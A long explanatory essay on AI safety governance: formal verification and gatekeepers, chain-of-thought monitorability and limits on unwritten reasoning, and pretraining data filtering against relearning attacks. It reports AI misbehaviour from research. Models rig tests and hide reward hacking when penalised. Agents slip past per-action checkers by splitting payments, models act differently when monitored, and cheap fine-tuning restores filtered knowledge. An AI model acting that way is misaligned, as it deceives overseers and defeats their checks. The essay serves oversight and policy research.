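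As proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes more of the difficulty. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark that tests whether AI can write code with proofs. They judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications to be arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. An AI could prove that its code meets such a specification and still have written the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that although AI-written proofs have found real bugs in commercial software, finding them doesn't establish that the rest of the code is correct.

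### Why the physical world is harder

A program is already close to a mathematical object, because the processor's designers define what each instruction does and "does not crash" has an exact meaning. Where a definition is missing, researchers can build a copy and compare it with the original. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite thousands of functions from the standard Python interpreter in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. Researchers cannot check a model of the power grid this way, because they cannot cause tens of thousands of power failures to see whether it is accurate.

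An AI model is also software, so developers could prove that the program running it never crashes or reads outside its own memory. That proof would be useful for security, but it would still hold if the model were planning a blackout, because it covers only the computer's behaviour, not what happens when someone carries out the plan.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a forum post, develops this objection. A proof manipulates symbols, so a proof about the physical world is a proof about a model of it. Accurate predictions also need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to obtain. Dickson thinks the systems involved in the most serious threats, such as the human body, are too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees. Anyone can recheck a proof about software on their own computer, but checking a proof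 about a machine also requires inspecting the machine to confirm that it still matches the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They note that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both replies are sound, but a model that includes great uncertainty about the human body will seldom support a useful proof.

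They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose it to avoid whatever is hard to predict, while a verifier has to judge whatever plan it receives. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no person can audit.

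For now, the best prospects are tasks that need only a small model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted location or obey a remote off-switch. A synthesiser that refuses a fixed list of sequences needs only correct software and hardware, but proving that a new sequence is harmless would require the model of the human body that Dickson thinks nobody can build.

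Another option is to replace part of a neural network with ordinary code that does the same job, and then verify the code. *The Singapore Consensus* illustrates how far this might go with the example of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but not their own method of recognising their mother. Any skill that nobody can turn into code would have to stay in the network or be left out.

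### Checking an agent's steps

Nobody has an adequate model of most of the work that language-model agents do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safety for these agents, and found no system that gives a formal guarantee for a whole task.

The first difficulty is turning an instruction into a formal specification. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into a standard planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Many of the failures would be hard to notice because a translation can follow the rules of the formal language and still mean something else, in which case the verifier would prove that the agent obeyed the wrong instruction.

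Most systems in use check each action as the agent takes it. In one study of a household agent, this kind of monitor reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But checking each action may not be enough for an agent to finish its work safely. In another study, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax.

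If a checker stops 94% of unsafe actions and an agent tries ten different unsafe actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 46%, assuming the checker's errors are independent. An agent can also reach a forbidden result through permitted steps, for example by splitting one large payment into several small ones that each fall below the approval limit.

The 5% figure comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty. More capable agents may finish more tasks within the rules, or they may be better at finding ways around them. The result shows that a company can't get the assurance of a proof about the whole plan by adding a filter that approves one action at a time. Guaranteed safe AI requires such a proof, so the result is not direct evidence against it.

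### What no gatekeeper can certify

Two papers from 2026 argue that there are limits to verification which no amount of computing power could overcome. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, published in April, uses a measure of how much information a case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a case x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that for large enough n, no sound and fixed system of proof can establish the statement

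x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find the first one that proves K(x) > n for some x, and print that x. The program would be a short description of x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem is about proving that a case both complies and exceeds that level of complexity. Its proof depends entirely on the second part, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be unprovable, whatever the policy. A verifier only has to prove that the case complies. To check that a car is travelling below 50 kilometres an hour, for example, it needs to compare two numbers, however complicated the street is.

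*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) gives a stronger result. It considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. The gatekeeper may approve a program only on finite evidence that a machine can check. One rule is that a program must never open a safe.

Watching a program will eventually expose any violation of a rule such as "never open the safe", but no method can certify every program that obeys the rule. For any computation, someone could write a program that performs it and then opens the safe. This program obeys the rule exactly when the computation never ends. A gatekeeper that could certify every obedient program could therefore confirm, for every endless computation, that it never ends. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out.

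Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the program finds a counterexample, it opens the safe. Certifying this program as safe would amount to proving the conjecture, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared.

A time limit makes it possible to check every program correctly, since the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation until the limit. But any gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit to check some programs. These difficult cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and they arise mainly when someone constructs them on purpose.

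### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

A gatekeeper can refuse any program it can't prove safe, so it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It would refuse the Goldbach program, but with no practical loss. Pérez-Acle accepts this and proposes a more modest goal, a checkable list that contains everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse. The gatekeeper can also require the AI to submit a proof with each plan, which gives the AI a reason to write plans that are easy to prove safe. Hasan also recommends proofs of this kind, and the recommendation doesn't depend on the flawed conclusion.

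So the impossibility results limit how much useful work a gatekeeper can approve, but they are not a strong argument against gatekeepers. The difficulty of modelling the world probably limits that work far more. For example, a gatekeeper that followed its rule strictly would reject a proposal to test a new drug, because nobody can prove what the drug will do in a human body. It would refuse nearly all medical research for the same reason. Its designers could accept a higher δ for such work, but they would still need a model good enough to calculate the risk.

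Caution costs money even where good models exist. If the hypothetical grid operator allowed for two failures of 1,200 megawatts, it would need 2,700 megawatts of spare capacity instead of the 1,600 in the approved plan. Customers would pay for the extra 1,100 megawatts in almost every half-hour of the year, although it would matter in only a few. An operator under pressure to cut costs can get more plans approved by narrowing the model's assumptions, and every proof will still be valid under those assumptions.

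Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to take less work over time, because developers can reuse specifications and methods for each new system. The proofs for 123 libraries support that expectation for software. But reuse doesn't reduce the loss when a gatekeeper refuses a plan, and a competitor whose agent has no gatekeeper avoids that loss. Dalrymple and colleagues would address this by making developers of AI above some threshold of risk or capability responsible for demonstrating its safety.

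Such a rule would be unusually easy to check in one respect, because an inspector could run the proof checker without trusting the developer or understanding the AI. The inspector would still need evidence that the proof applies to the system in use and not to an earlier version, which Ammann lists among the problems still needing research. Someone would also have to approve the model and the specification, including the value of δ. Engineers and regulators have long experience of setting such limits for power grids, but no regulator has comparable experience with an agent that can write software, send emails and spend money.

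## Can an AI's reasoning be kept readable?

A gatekeeper can check an agent's plan without knowing why the agent chose it, but most oversight of today's agents depends on knowing why. An agent might delete a file because the user asked it to, or because the file records a mistake the agent made. The command is the same in both cases, but the agent's chain of thought may reveal the reason. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

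### Why hard problems need written steps

Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,738 times 6,291. Language models have a similar limit. To choose each word, a typical model passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers can perform, the model can't solve it while producing a single word. But it can write down an intermediate result, take that back in at the first layer, and continue from there.

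In this design, results from the last layer can get back to the first only as written words. A word from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, since log₂ 200,000 is 17.6. A model's internal state might be 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits. So if a problem is hard enough, the model has to write out some of its working. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as the source of the opportunity for overseers.

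Other designs avoid this bottleneck. A model with latent reasoning feeds its internal numbers back in without turning them into words. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a word, so it can do more steps without writing anything. People can't directly read the internal numbers in either design. Public evidence on how much looping harms monitoring is limited. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) identifies only one open family of models, Ouro, that reasons well and lets researchers vary the number of loops.

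### The case for preserving it

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for protecting readable reasoning. The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They accept that monitoring a chain of thought misses some misbehaviour, as every known oversight method does, but they think it promising enough to use alongside other methods. They warn that developers could lose the ability to monitor reasoning through decisions made for other reasons, and recommend that developers consider how each such decision affects monitorability.

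This request is modest, because a developer could consider the effect and go ahead anyway. But it treats readable reasoning as a property of the design that several choices can weaken.

| Design choice | How it could make reasoning harder to monitor |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Loops or internal feedback let a model do more steps without words |
| Training pressure on the written reasoning | A model that loses reward for bad thoughts may learn not to write them |
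| Amount of reinforcement learning | Training rewards text that leads to a good result, whether or not people can follow it |
| Model size and pretraining | A more capable network needs fewer written steps for the same problem |
| Training on text from other models | The model may gain more control over what its reasoning reveals |

### Penalising bad thoughts

Training a model not to have bad thoughts is an obvious use for readable reasoning, but it can teach the model to hide them. Suppose a coding model writes that it can't fix a bug and will rig the test instead, and a monitor takes away reward for this. The model can recover the reward by fixing the bug, or by rigging the test without mentioning it. If the bug is too hard for it, only rigging the test without mentioning it earns the reward.

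Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this kind of training on programming tasks in 2025. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) recounts their finding that optimising a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can encourage it to conceal reward hacking. The cheating then continues but overseers lose the evidence of it, so they are worse off than if they had left the bad thoughts alone.

The remedy is to keep the chain of thought away from whatever scores the model, which developers have found harder than it sounds. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of the programs that scored recent OpenAI models in training could see the models' reasoning. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models. OpenAI's analysis found no sign that the exposure had damaged its models' monitorability, and Redwood's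 reviewer mostly agreed. So limited accidental exposure may do little harm. But a company can break the rule without noticing, so a regulator would have to inspect the training code and records to enforce it.

### OpenAI's measurements

Guan, Wang and colleagues developed OpenAI's main method of measuring how much a chain of thought reveals in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The method uses three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint, and a monitor has to detect the effect in the model's reasoning. A process test uses problems with known solutions and checks whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something about the output, such as whether the model cheated on the tests for its code.

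The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale they studied. They also found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match the capability of a larger model that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power.

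Another worry is that models might learn to control their written reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about the content or form of their reasoning. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse with more post-training (training after the initial pretraining on text) and when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI took the models' poor control as good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it.

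OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, was less encouraging. They measured how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they control their chain of thought when they use one. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase this control. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did lower perplexity, which means that a model predicts text better. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

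The evidence about control is mixed. OpenAI found in March that post-training reduced control and in November that reinforcement learning could increase it. The difference may depend on the models and the kind of training. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes it as an open question whether more control reduces monitorability at all.

The finding about perplexity is harder to dismiss because there is a clear reason for it. To predict the number that follows "the answer is", a network has to work out the answer inside its layers, without writing anything first. Pretraining therefore directly rewards unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. Much else changes between model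 generations, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of perplexity, but it is consistent with pretraining rewarding unwritten reasoning. If the finding holds, readable reasoning conflicts with the main thing developers do to improve their models.

### How much models can now do unwritten

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested leading models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. For each model, they estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that it could complete with a 50% success rate. They report that this length has doubled roughly every year.

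The latest models may be improving faster than that. AISI tests models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would take almost three years, although the two studies measured different things.

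AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not design it to. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that a new technique improved Astra's performance and may have made its thinking less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. If OpenAI is right, this is arguably more worrying, because developers can lose readability without choosing to.

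### Whether the text reflects the computation

Even a long chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the model's answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* cites experiments in which hints and biased prompts changed models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. One explanation is that the model worked out its answer internally, then wrote a justification. If so, monitoring should still work on problems that are too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning.

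*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines several levels at which a model might need its chain of thought. Experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families showed monitoring failures at three of those levels. A model can need the text to reach its answer even when the text doesn't reveal what a monitor is looking for.

Another experiment suggests how this can happen. For *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers gave reasoning written by models that had learned to cheat to a model that had not, and measured how often that model then cheated. Some of the reasoning led to high-scoring output even though it was not monitorable. In one task, the reasoning often ended with the score that the cheating was meant to produce, and the second model copied that score.

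*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three failures: the text lacks the information, the text contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor misreads a clear statement. A better monitor can help with the last two but can't recover information that was never written down. The paper also reports some success in training models to be more monitorable, including models that had become less so. It leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training or deliberate evasion.

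Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. A monitor can act on a sentence in which an agent plans to steal a password without having a full account of the computation. But a clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence of safety than an incriminating one is of danger, and a developer who wants to show that a model is safe has to rely on clean ones. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses what a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would require. Developers would have to show, among other things, that the model could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. This becomes harder to show as models get better at unwritten reasoning.

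### Reading the network directly

If models stop writing down their reasoning, overseers might be able to read it from the network itself. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out what they represent. Anthropic's team long aimed at a full account of how models work, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

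Some of the new tools translate a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens does this for concepts represented in the middle layers. If a model is asked for the capital of the country that contains Mount Fuji, it might write only "Tokyo", while such a tool might show "Japan" partway through. The lens works by averaging, over many positions in a text, how small changes in the internal numbers affect the output. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the internal states into groups and largely discards those that give poor readings, which recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

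Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model has been difficult to produce, but that translating its internal numbers into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, because researchers can check a translation against the correct one only in test cases where they already know the intermediate steps. Training a model to pass such a tool's checks could also teach it to evade them, as in Baker's experiment. Outside inspectors would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which most leading companies do not release.

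### A ban on unreadable reasoning

A literal ban on unreadable reasoning would outlaw every neural network, since all of them compute with numbers that people can't read. A workable version would limit how much a model may compute between one written word and the next. An inspector with access to the code could measure this by multiplying the number of layers by the number of loops. A model that runs 40 layers three times has a depth of 120. The rule would need to cap this total, because a ban on loops alone would let a developer build 120 separate layers. It would also have to ban feeding internal numbers from the last layer back to the first.

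A limit on depth would be a design standard, and inspectors could check it almost as easily as the height of a guard rail. But a low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Better pretraining can let a model do more with the same number of layers, and a model can write plenty of text that reveals little. OpenAI denies that Astra does its thinking in a hidden layer. If that's true, Astra might comply with the rule and still solve 40-minute problems without writing anything.

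A regulator could instead limit what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, using tests like AISI's. This would address the danger more directly, but a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. Also, if lower perplexity reliably brings more unwritten reasoning, developers might be able to comply only by no longer improving pretraining, which would limit their models' overall capability.

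How much the architectural rule would hold developers back depends on how useful latent reasoning turns out to be. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* presents *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report based on 25 expert interviews. The experts disagreed about whether architectures that use latent reasoning would become dominant. If they don't, a ban would have little effect, good or bad. If they do, it would matter a great deal, and companies would have a strong reason to oppose it or move their training elsewhere. That is an argument for adopting the rule early, before anyone has built a business on latent reasoning.

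### A minimum monitorability score

The other option is a performance standard, under which a model must reach a certain score when a specified monitor reads its reasoning. Many of the tools for this already exist. Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its metric in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has proposed monitorability as the first shared safety threshold for developers. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice already has developers file reports on monitorability with the EU's AI Office.

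A monitor can score well and still be a weak safeguard. If one run in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, a million runs would include 100 bad ones. The monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work would catch 90 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms. The company would have to investigate more than 500 alarms for each real case, or raise the threshold for an alarm and miss more real cases. A standard should therefore limit false alarms separately instead of relying on one combined score.

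The score also depends on the monitor. A developer could raise it by testing with a stronger monitor, which helps only if the same monitor watches the model in use. Developers could also train on published tests. *Monitorability Is Trainable* gives reason to hope that training can produce real improvements, but a regulator would need unpublished tests to distinguish these from improvements limited to the published ones. AISI has found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, so even an unpublished test may not represent ordinary use.

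*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers an easier check. A general language model rates a chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This would catch text that has collapsed into fragments, but not a clear and complete justification written after the answer was chosen.

To meet a minimum score, companies would mainly have to use more computing power and accept slower responses, because the known ways to raise the score include longer reasoning and smaller models. Meeting the minimum would probably become harder over time. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a minimum set at GPT-5.6 Sol's level could have blocked Astra's release. O'Keefe and Winter would presumably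 accept that result, since they argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that advances in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. A regulator who agrees would have to set the minimum before seeing which popular product falls below it, and decide in advance what evidence from internal tools, if any, could make up for a low score.

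## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model?

A developer can monitor a model's reasoning only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can download them and run the model unobserved. But if the model never learned how to make a biological weapon, people can't find out how simply by asking it.

### Refusing, removing and never supplying

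The most common safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the knowledge stays in the model's parameters, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. Anyone who has the parameters can also undo the refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. One method, RMU, trains the model until text on the dangerous topic produces scrambled internal numbers, while text on other topics produces much the same numbers as before. Developers can also filter the training data, deleting documents on the topic before training the model.

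Unlearning is convenient because it doesn't require training a new model, but it has usually been easy to reverse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a small number of relevant samples fully restored the lost knowledge, and attacks aimed at recovering biology knowledge also brought back knowledge of cybersecurity. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that this happens because unlearning mostly changes the dominant patterns in a model's internal numbers, which retraining easily restores. Changes to the minor patterns lasted longer.

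### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). It measured the models' "proxy" knowledge, which is knowledge of biology facts that are fairly harmless themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need.

The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the topic, then used software to search the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept. The stronger of two filters deleted all the others. The weaker filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier, a small program trained on labelled examples, which kept about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of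 the computing power used for training.

The standard multiple-choice test could overstate a model's knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

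The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models learned some of the material, but O'Brien reports that they still performed well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an honest user might do, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models any knowledge of the forbidden topic.

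This resistance is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such attack costs about $50, and for reversing the safeguard under $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data. The team that built the test and its document collection reported spending over $200,000 on them. Nobody knows how good an attacker's documents would need to be, so it is hard to say how much protection the need for good data gives.

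The filter failed completely against a simpler attack, which was to put the relevant information in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of scientific papers, with instructions to make each one hard for a non-expert to answer without the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking did prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt.

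### Anthropic's experiment and the effect of scale

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to delete documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

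The later studies used smaller models than O'Brien's but trained them at several sizes to see how the effect of filtering changes with size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

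Token filtering was also harder to undo. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge after token filtering as after unlearning with RMU. After document filtering, the method O'Brien and Chen used, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's skill on any topic is mostly general knowledge of language, which it can get from other text, while more of a large model's skill comes from facts specific to the topic. If so, filtering should matter more for the models that worry people most. But the leading models of late 2026 are far larger than 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and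 Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied protein models, which are confined to one field. When they left viral proteins out of the training data, the models became worse at predicting those proteins but not others. The effect was again greater in larger models. Undoing it also cost more in larger models, but still less than $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost of data is not much of an obstacle here, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. The AI company Scale and its research partners also report that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models despite filtering.

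A developer can make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically adjusted the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to match an unfiltered model as they did when the developer had only filtered. If the same factor applied to the protein models, the $80 attack would cost about $1,600, which might deter a casual user but not an organised group.

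### What filtering cannot do

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Making vaccines draws on some of the same biology as making weapons, and no filter can cleanly separate the two if the same paper is useful for both. Anthropic later decided not to rely on filtering to prevent misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had a small effect, and the company expected that a filter broad enough to work would make its models much less useful for science. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how well its filters worked.

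A company could train two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a full one for approved scientists. Roland and colleagues have a cheaper method. During training, text on a dangerous topic, such as virology, mainly updates a small separate module, which the developer can later switch off for most users or delete before publishing the model. This method also works better than filtering when some of the dangerous text isn't labelled. With half the labels missing, a filtered model still contained as much knowledge of the forbidden topics as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. For a model with its modules switched off, the figure was 60%. However, modules, like filters, can't separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge when the two are thoroughly mixed.

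A capable model might also work out what it was never told. According to one reply to O'Brien's summary, a model that knows enough general physics and chemistry could reconstruct the missing facts, and preventing this would mean crippling its general reasoning. This seems right for facts that follow from general principles, but it is less convincing for facts that people had to discover by experiment, because several theories may be plausible until someone tests them. Experiments on models so far provide little evidence about this because the models were too weak to do much reasoning.

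Web search is the more immediate problem, because an agent that can look things up is effectively a model with the answer in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model adds little. That is true of facts that anyone can find and understand. But an agent adds a good deal if it can find twenty technical papers, work out which are reliable and explain how they fit together, even if it knew none of them beforehand.

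Filtering protects even less against loss of control. An agent would need planning and programming skills to evade its overseers, and developers want it to have those skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage its work, and Rathi and Radford would consider removing information about tests and monitoring. Either kind of filtering might make a model slower to think of such strategies, but it would not remove any reason the model had to use them.

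### Why it suits openly released models

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check what users ask and what the model answers, block people who misuse it, and fix a jailbreak the day someone reports it. None of this works for a downloaded model, because its new owner can delete the checks and the company can't recall the copies. Leaving out dangerous knowledge is one of the few safeguards that a developer can build into the model's parameters, and undoing it takes suitable data and some skill.

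Developers already use filtering this way. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of an open model it released in August 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers tested the model by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in hacking. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of biological risk. This test is more informative than a filter's error rate because it includes both retraining and search.

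According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model openly. Filtering alone is a weak justification if the missing data are public and an attacker can restore them for $80.

### Writing the rule and checking it

Most design constraints are hard to inspect because they depend on what happens inside a neural network, but a filter is an ordinary program that sorts text before the network trains on it. An inspector can run the filter again and compare the results. A rule could name the topics to be filtered out, require developers to filter every stage of training, and set a maximum score on a test of that knowledge. The first two requirements are a design standard, and the third is a performance standard.

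| Evidence an auditor would need | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The filter's code, topic definitions and cut-off score | Whether the filter covers the topics in the rule |
| Samples of deleted and kept documents | How much harmless science the filter deletes and how much dangerous text it misses |
| Records of the data used at every stage of training | Whether the developer trained on the filtered text and added nothing back later |
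| Two smaller models, trained with and without the filter | How much of the ignorance comes from the filter |
| Scores on unpublished tests, before and after a fixed amount of hostile retraining, and with relevant text supplied | How much protection remains under attack |

Random samples of the kept documents would not be enough. If an auditor reads 10,000 of them and finds nothing dangerous, the share of dangerous documents could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. In a collection of 100 million documents, that would be 30,000 dangerous documents, more than the entire set that O'Brien's team used to retrain its models. The auditor should also search the kept text with an independent list of terms and read the documents that narrowly passed the filter.

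A good classifier score doesn't guarantee that filtering will work, either. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier that did best on artificial test documents didn't help on real ones. Adding it as a second check slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, when the aim was to lower it. This is a good reason for a rule to require tests of the trained model as well as the filter.

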